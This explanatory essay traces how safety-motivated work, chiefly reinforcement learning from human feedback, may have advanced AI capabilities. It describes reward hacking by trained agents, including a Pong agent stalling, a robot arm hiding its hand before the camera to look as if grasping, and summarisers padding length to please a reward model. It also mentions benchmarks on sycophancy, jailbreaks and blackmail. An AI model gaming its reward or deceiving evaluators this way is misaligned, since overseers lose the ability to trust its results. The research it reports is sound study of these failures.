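# When AI safety research advances capabilities: human feedback, interpretability-inspired architectures and world models

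## How to tell whether a safety idea advanced capabilities

AI safety research tries to prevent AI from causing harm, while capabilities research tries to make AI systems able to do more. Several common methods in AI development came from researchers who gave safety as their reason for pursuing them, although people often treat the two fields as separate or even opposed. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. A lesser-known example is the work of safety-minded researchers who described induction heads, small mechanisms inside language models that copy patterns. Induction heads later influenced the design of new models. Whether such work sped up AI, and by how much, is a historical question as well as a technical one, and it is easy to get wrong.

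### The machine learning involved

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, cut into word fragments called "tokens", and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't necessarily do what someone asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

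Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of example answers, which the network learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. A *policy* chooses actions, an *environment* responds to them, and the outcome is graded with a single number, the *reward*. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. In a video game, the policy presses the buttons, the game is the environment and the score can serve as the reward. A language model is itself the policy, and its actions are the tokens it writes. Its environment may be just a user's prompt or a whole computer on which it runs commands. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer.

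Attention is part of the network's design, not a way to train it. At each token, the network computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" for every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's information goes into the prediction. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, stack many layers of attention, and each layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel in units called attention heads. Because the network has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, processing long texts takes a lot of computation.

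### Side effects of safety research

An AI system's capabilities are whatever it can do, regardless of its aims. A safety-motivated idea is one whose authors said at the time that they were pursuing it to prevent harm from AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls any general ability that such an idea adds a *capabilities externality*. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to improve on model A's score on some safety measure. Model B does so and is otherwise no more able than A. Model C also does better at general tasks, and that added ability is the externality. The paper gives human feedback as another example, because users prefer intelligent models, so training a model to satisfy them tends to make it more intelligent.

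Whether work counts as safety or capabilities research depends partly on how people classify it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic divided its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (checking whether those methods work). It put RLHF among the alignment capabilities, and noted that safety researchers often debate whether RLHF "really" was safety research, since it also generates economic value. Anthropic said it was, partly because later safety techniques depended on it. Anthropic sells models, so it has a stake in the answer, but later techniques did depend on RLHF. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide for researchers, goes further and recommends projects because they advance both.

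### New ability and usable ability

A training method can extend a model's abilities or make existing ones easier to use. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that the process used to train its early RLHF models "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out through prompts. OpenAI argued that this training had limited capacity to teach the model anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

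One way to test such a claim is to give the model many attempts at a problem before the further training as well as after it. Suppose a pretrained model solves a maths problem in 5 of 1,000 attempts, and in 900 of 1,000 after further training. The ability looks new if each model gets one attempt, but given a thousand attempts and a way to check the answers, both would almost certainly solve the problem. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the gain is large at k = 1 and vanishes at large k, the pretrained model probably had the ability already.

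*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that pattern for models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The base model could already produce the successful lines of reasoning, and the range of reasoning available to the model often narrowed during training. Training on a stronger model's outputs widened that range. Two papers from 2026 disagree with the 2025 paper about reinforcement learning. In *KARL* (2026), an agent's best result in two attempts after three rounds of training beat the base model's best in sixteen, which the paper treats as evidence of ability that the base model lacked. However, the 2025 finding concerned much larger numbers of attempts than sixteen. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning adds new ability, because practice on solvable sub-tasks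 let models build complex chains of reasoning they previously lacked.

The mathematics helps to explain why this dispute is hard to settle. Much of the training that follows pretraining rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting away from its pretrained version. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the ideal outcome as

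q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the pretrained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and q is the probability after training. Training of this kind multiplies old probabilities. If one answer starts out a thousand times rarer than another, it overtakes once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. An answer with probability zero would stay at zero. But language models give almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in the strict sense a model could "already" produce nearly anything. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search, which they call its accessible support. That is a sensible repair, though it means that the line between new and existing ability moves whenever the budget does.

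The answer also depends on the starting model. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question has no general answer, because the result depends on whether the base model can perform the individual steps of a task and whether it ever completes the whole task. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that had mastered every step still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. They began to improve after a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps.

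An improvement in usable ability still matters in practice, even when it adds no new skills. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. The agent may have had every skill it needed all along, but a user would reasonably say that it can now do something it could not do before.

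### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether a better score on a safety benchmark (a fixed test with a numerical result) means only that the model is safer. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary capability tests, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They rescaled each test's scores to the same mean and spread, then extracted the first principal component, the weighted mix of tests along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's position along this component as its capabilities score.

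They then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that higher meant safer. Spearman correlation compares rankings rather than raw numbers. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
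|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Absence of social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
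| WMDP (biosecurity) | Absence of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, the practice named in the title.

The study is good evidence about what can be inferred from a safety score. It is weaker evidence about capabilities externalities, because a correlation across models does not show that any particular safety method made a model more capable. Some of the high correlations are also less damning than they look. Safety researchers use QuALITY in experiments on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided. Plain accuracy on its questions can be expected to rise with general ability, since it does not measure how well anyone supervised the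 model.

These 2024 figures cover models that are now old, and the researchers expected them to change. In a forum summary, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, they noted that TruthfulQA scores had tracked capability less closely among weaker models, and predicted that sycophancy scores might likewise come to track it more closely as models improved. Some of the same researchers then built a test that measures honesty, meaning not lying under pressure, separately from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

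Later results are mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable computer-using agents were generally, but not reliably, safer, while *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) described cases where safety fell as reasoning improved. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of up to 22 models from 2024–25 on two knowledge tests with the models' behaviour. Knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary agent tasks, at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Correlations based on few models are likely to change as more are added. With about 40 models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and +0.34, and an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks went from −0.64 across seven models to +0.02 across eighteen.

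The tests are also limited in what they cover. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% tested only for risks that the designers had defined in advance.

### Four questions for each case

A score cannot settle whether a safety idea advanced capabilities, so we have to look at the idea's history, including why researchers pursued it. The best evidence of their motives is what they wrote at the time, because people can add the label "safety" afterwards. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher counts as safety work by default, and they add that the label also helps with public relations and grant applications. Motives can also be mixed, as when OpenAI said in 2022 that it used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful,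 and more aligned".

Citations, reused code and shared researchers can all be evidence of how an idea moved from safety research into capabilities work. Citations are the weakest of the three, because researchers cite many papers they did not need. Reused code is stronger evidence, and so is a person who worked on the method in one project and then brought it to another.

One way to tell whether a safety idea advanced capabilities is to measure how much it improved a model's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C uses the new method, and an unimproved model would need an estimated C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. For InstructGPT, the family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 with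 human feedback, they estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language tests, and no gain on many more. The first figure is so large because extra pretraining does little for instruction-following, so it does not mean that RLHF was worth a 3,900-fold larger training run in general. Davidson and colleagues also say that they lack high confidence in any single estimate.

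The last question is what would have happened without the idea. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence is indirect: whether other groups were working on something similar, how hard the remaining steps were, and who had a reason to take them. The idea's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This effect can be small even when the measured effect is large.

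### Reckoning a counterfactual effect

Suppose, for example, that a new training method adds 10% to the field's yearly progress, and that safety researchers publish it two years before anyone else would have. If an ordinary year's progress is one unit, the field covers 2.2 units in those two years instead of 2.0. After that, the field would have had the method either way and would advance at the same speed, so the gap stays at 0.2 units. The early publication therefore puts the field about 0.2 years, or roughly ten weeks, ahead.

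The calculation multiplies the yearly gain by the head start, so the two matter equally. If a rival group would have published six months later, the same method puts the field only 0.05 years ahead, less than three weeks. The calculation also holds only if the method speeds up all later progress. If the method gives a single jump instead, the lead disappears once someone else would have published it.

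The 10% estimate covers only the technical contribution. It leaves out the effects on investment and competition, which may well be larger and are much harder to measure. A method that turns a laboratory model into something people will pay for brings in money for chips and staff, which further speeds up yearly progress. A successful product can also push rivals to release their own systems sooner.

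Whether an idea sped up AI is also a separate question from whether it was good on balance. A method could bring powerful systems ten weeks closer but make them far easier to control, or it could speed up nothing but lead people to trust a system more than they should. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that a method improves the balance between safety and capability, and do not treat capabilities as good or bad in themselves. Anthropic framed the choice as a trade-off in which safety research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous systems, but studying only models far behind the best ones would slow work that the company considers vital.

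## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2015–2017

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to specify one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to turn "clean" into a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and if the formula is only roughly right, the robot can often score well without doing what anyone wanted. They proposed showing people pairs of short video clips of the agent and asking which they preferred. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those choices and supplies the reward. The RLHF that OpenAI later used on language models developed directly from this method.

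### Christiano's reasons

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, had been writing about the idea since 2015. His concern was alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible strategy was to have people, perhaps with help from AI, rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the model to produce actions that would be rated highly. He contrasted this with trying to specify human values formally.

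Christiano did not expect the simple version to be enough. Consequences are hard to evaluate, and a model might behave well until it could do serious harm faster than anyone could correct it. He hoped to address these problems with more elaborate methods, such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they could not judge alone. But those methods also learn from expensive human judgements. He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on such judgements was impractical for "more boring reasons", so they were not interested in the deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

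Christiano wrote this account after RLHF had become commercially important and controversial, so hindsight may have shaped it, but his early posts support it. In *Learn policies or goals?*, he listed the objection that training a policy directly "requires expensive feedback about individual decisions". In *Efficient feedback*, he imagined training a system to answer questions. If the system imitates human answers, it gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one, and it learns to guess when it does not know something a person would know. People could score the system's own answers instead, but those answers change as it learns, so people would have to keep scoring new ones.

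His proposed remedy contained much of the 2017 design. An "evaluator" would learn to predict people's ratings while the question-answering system trained against it, and people would judge only the most informative cases. He also thought comparisons might work better than scores, because scores would need constant readjustment as the system improved. He wanted cheaper feedback because methods with more human involvement tended to be preferable for what he called AI control, and because the cost was already holding back research on those methods.

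The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended a $50,000 grant for Christiano's work on human oversight. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), he said that a person could spend several hours analysing a decision that a machine had made in one second, so he wanted to ask people only about the decisions where their answers would most reduce uncertainty.

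When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with simulated feedback, in which a program would answer the questions according to a known rule. That would have shown that a practical number of answers was enough. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that going straight to real people would be more compelling. The project became a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team, and the experiments used both simulated and human feedback.

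### How the method works

Three processes run at the same time, none waiting for the others. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. The system selects pairs of one- to two-second clips from recordings of the policy's behavior and shows each pair to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model trains on all of these answers except "can't tell". The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy learns.

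The reward model r̂ assigns a number to each observation o and action a, and the sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's total. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² with probability

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) / [exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) + exp(Σ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ))]

This follows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

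Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] + μ(2) log P̂[σ² ≻ σ¹]]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons in the database and μ records the person's answer. If the person chose clip 1, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. For a tie, both are one half. The loss is low when the reward model gave a high probability to the choices people actually made.

Suppose someone is teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. In clip 1 the robot turns halfway over, and in clip 2 it falls on its side. The reward model gives the clips total rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chooses clip 1, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they choose clip 2. Training corrects the gap between the two totals in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected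 clip, so the correction is larger after the unexpected choice (0.73) than after the expected one (0.27).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so the comparisons cannot determine a zero point for the reward. The system therefore rescales the predicted rewards to a standard mean and spread before training the policy on them.

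People also sometimes press the wrong key. If two totals are 10 apart and the person picks the clip with the lower one, the formula gives that choice a probability of about 0.00005 and a loss of 10, so one slip can distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Either choice then has a probability of at least 5%, so the loss from a single answer cannot exceed about 3.

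In most of the experiments, the system trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and used their average as the reward. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, it drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most. A person's answer teaches the system more if the models predict a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance that clip 1 will be preferred than if all three predict 0.8. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

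### Robots and Atari games

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure how well it had done. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and removed indirect clues, such as an episode ending when a robot fell over. They compared agents that learned from people's answers with agents that learned from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score.

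On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as answers simulated by a program to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward guided the agents earlier by rewarding behaviour that usually comes before success. On the Ant robot task, human answers worked clearly better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

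Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 simulated answers matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on simulated answers improved substantially but never caught up. The Q*bert agent trained on human feedback could not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The best result was in the racing game Enduro. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it seldom discovers what earns points, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The resulting agent beat the standard algorithm used for comparison, and Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described its play as superhuman in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*.

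Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, while the other curves average three or five runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run, so the ranking on any one game is weak evidence, and the pattern across fifteen tasks is more convincing.

The cost figures were the most direct answer to the doubts Christiano had met. People took three to five seconds to answer a typical question, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the labour at about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing at about $25. Human judgement had become about as cheap as the computing, at least for short clips that anyone could assess at a glance. In the conference version of the paper, the team reported that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

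### The backflip

The best-known demonstration on a task without a score used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant.

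Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

The researchers themselves supplied the feedback for all three of these new behaviours, although DeepMind's announcement gave the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach. The contractors, who did not know the algorithm, taught only tasks with an existing score, and they worked from written guidance about what counted as good play. The experiments therefore support the claims that feedback from non-experts can replace a known score and that experts can teach something new, but they did not test whether non-experts can teach something new. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei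 acknowledged that the results were limited to very simple environments.

### When the learned reward went wrong

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the human feedback at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so the same rally repeated indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play. As the policy improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged. The reward model's predictions there were little better than guesses, and training pushed the policy towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimated. Leike and colleagues called this *reward hacking*. The remedy was to keep collecting feedback throughout training, so that people could correct the reward model as new behaviour appeared.

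OpenAI's announcement described a failure that asking people more questions would not have fixed. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model may have predicted people's answers well, but the answers were wrong because people could not judge depth from the video. The researchers solved this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. They could do this because they knew what a real grasp looked like and could see what had fooled the evaluator, which may not be true of harder tasks. Christiano had expected this kind of failure from the beginning, because training on people's evaluations rewards whatever looks good to them.

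### Earlier work with other aims

The idea of learning a reward from people predates 2017 and began outside AI safety. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, built an agent that modelled a human trainer's reactions and chose the actions it predicted the trainer would like most. Knox and Stone (2009), in a fuller account titled *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explained that they wanted agents to learn from fewer serious mistakes and people who could not program to be able to teach them. One of their examples was a self-driving car, which should not have to learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. This safety concern is about accidents during learning rather than an advanced system pursuing the wrong goal.

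In the main TAMER experiment, nine people trained agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Most earlier learning methods had cleared almost none by that point, although the best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. TAMER was fast partly because it did not plan ahead. Its design assumed that the trainer had considered an action's long-term effects, so it took the action with the highest predicted approval. The 2017 agents learned to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over time, which requires far more experience but lets an agent discover strategies that its trainer would not have thought of.

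Other researchers had replaced approval signals with comparisons. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, were interested in swarm robotics, where a designer knows how the whole swarm should behave but cannot specify each robot's reward. Their agent performed a complete run, an expert judged whether that run was better than the best so far, and the agent used the answer to choose what to try next. After about 15 judgements, the agent caught up with a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. The two tests were a toy driving task and a simulated cancer treatment, with a program playing the expert in both. Akrour and colleagues also suggested that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a run, and proposed learning from fragments as future work.

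Christiano and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed 2012 work by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which had already used short segments. Wilson's group had tested its method only on simulated answers, and assumed that the reward measured how close the agent was to some unknown target policy. Johannes Fürnkranz and others had studied the more general problem of reinforcement learning from preferences when no numerical reward is available. Akrour and colleagues described one method, by Weiwei Cheng, Fürnkranz and others, in which the agent tried out the available actions in each state and learned to rank them.

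The 2017 paper mainly added scale. Akrour's experiments had used hand-designed features and either small discrete problems or systems with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The new system handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari games from screen images. This required neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and a training process that still worked as the reward changed. Using short clips instead of whole runs also made better use of people's time. The researchers estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of the field, presents the work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning.

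### How far it was a safety idea

The project counts as safety-motivated, judging by what the researchers wrote at the time. Christiano had explained his reasons before he joined OpenAI, half of the collaboration came from DeepMind's safety team, and OpenAI introduced the result as a step towards safe AI systems. The paper also cites concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems.

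But the paper opens by arguing that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where a good reward function already existed, and that removing this restriction would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The abstract does not mention safety. This group took up the idea because of safety, but someone who cared only about more useful robots would also have had a good reason to do the same research, and Knox, Stone and Akrour had already started on it for reasons of that kind.

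It is harder to say how soon someone else would have made the same advance. Christiano and colleagues placed their work in a recent trend of combining reward learning with large neural networks, and cited several examples from 2016 and 2017 that learned from demonstrations. James MacGlashan and colleagues also published experiments with live human feedback in 2017. This suggests that someone would have applied preference learning to deep reinforcement learning within a few years anyway. Christiano's memory that most researchers thought human evaluation too expensive is evidence against this, but it is one participant's recollection of the people he happened to talk to.

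The two groups kept developing the method on games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the agent first imitated a human expert, then improved using a reward model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons. But Christiano already wanted to move on to language models, which he considered the most important setting for studying learning from human feedback.

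## Human feedback in language models, 2017–2022

In mid-2017, Christiano built a prototype that applied human feedback to text, with help from Alec Radford, who later developed OpenAI's first GPT model. The prototype used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled that it "didn't look promising enough to scale up". A little over five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with a more developed version of the method.

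Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the time of the prototype. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge claims too hard to check alone. In 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models. Christiano had hoped to finish a first project by mid-2018, but the team had to build much of its software while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, and did not finish the project until 2019.

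Quotations in *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, suggest that work on human feedback was one of the reasons people at OpenAI gave for building larger language models. The essay quotes Irving's recollection that the team struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". It also quotes Amodei, who told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. The essay's author understands that Irving supported scaling up for this purpose and that Christiano opposed it. The essay is sharply critical of the people it describes, and its account of these disagreements is second-hand because its author joined OpenAI only in 2021.

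### Happy stories and copied summaries

Irving's team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Contractors read passages with four possible continuations each and picked the best one for each passage. The team trained a reward model on these choices, as in the 2017 experiments.

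In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a book excerpt in a particular style, either with a happy tone or with vivid physical description. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model for each. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. After 60,000 comparisons, contractors preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, skipping greetings and other preamble. The contractors slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the source.

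Copying's one real advantage was accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. The figures for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. In their instructions, Ziegler and colleagues told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers suspected that some contractors looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The weakness was in the human judgements, as it was with the robot that put its hand in front of the camera.

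The contractors' answers were also noisy. When picking the best of four texts, where chance agreement would be 25%, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a contractor agreed less than half the time.

One accident showed how literally the method optimizes its reward. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward and of a penalty that normally keeps the text fluent. Contractors had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

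Ziegler and colleagues described the work as important "both from a capability and safety perspective". They argued that imitation alone could not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes at length, and that safety proposals such as debate would require people and models to communicate in ordinary language. OpenAI's researchers therefore expected the method to make language models more capable.

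### Optimising a reward model too hard

Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, which returned to summarization and collected better data. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected judgements in large batches, not continuously during training as the 2019 project had. They also wrote detailed instructions, answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Contractors now chose between two summaries at a time and agreed with the researchers in 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

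The new models had the same design as GPT-3, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion weights. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gap came from length, because training on human feedback had made the models' summaries longer. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries to the users' own about 65% of the time. That model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news, although its summarisation training had used only Reddit posts.

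This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks that judgements are better training data than examples. The feedback took contractors thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have contractors put the same effort into writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate, so their supervised model learned from summaries written by Reddit users instead.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also measured what happens when a model trains too hard against its reward model. The researchers trained a series of models that were allowed to drift progressively further from the supervised model they started from, and asked contractors to compare each one's summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and then less than before. Eventually, higher predicted reward went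 with summaries that people liked less.

This was the same reward hacking that had appeared in Pong. One of the reward model's errors was a bias towards longer summaries. The researchers asked contractors to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A model trained against those scores has some incentive to pad its summaries. Older automatic measures were even worse. Optimising ROUGE, a standard score that counts words and phrases shared with a human summary, stopped improving summaries sooner and at a much lower quality.

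Stiennon and colleagues wrote that long-term concerns about AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives had partly motivated their work. They also listed translation, question answering and music generation as possible uses. According to Christiano, the team polished the method until it "seemed to be production-ready". Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and this effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, took over Christiano's former team.

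### The three stages

Lowe and Leike led the project that produced InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-stage procedure that became the standard form of RLHF for language models.

InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The resulting model usually attempted the task it was given, so people had sensible answers to compare in the next stage.

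Next, contractors ranked answers to train the reward model, with one contractor ranking between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt provided much more data than a single comparison would have. The reward model trained on these pairs with essentially the loss used in 2017. It had 6 billion weights even when the language model had 175 billion, because training the largest reward models could be unstable.

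In the last stage, the language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody judges these answers individually. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), came from OpenAI's John Schulman and others in 2017 and keeps each update small. It maximises

objective(φ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ r(x,y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain [ log π_RL(x) ]

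where φ stands for the weights of the model in training. The first average, E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎, runs over prompts x and the answers y that this model writes. π_RL(y|x) is the probability it gives to an answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model from the first stage gives to the same answer.

The reward r(x,y) is the reward model's score. The term with β penalizes drifting away from the supervised model. Suppose the model in training is 20 times as likely as the supervised model to give a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses about 0.3 points of reward. Averaged over the answers of the model in training, this logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

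The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. It also discourages the model from giving the same few answers to everything. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and rewarded happy text, their model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" The reward in that test came from a classifier trained on product reviews, and the classifier scored this as very positive.

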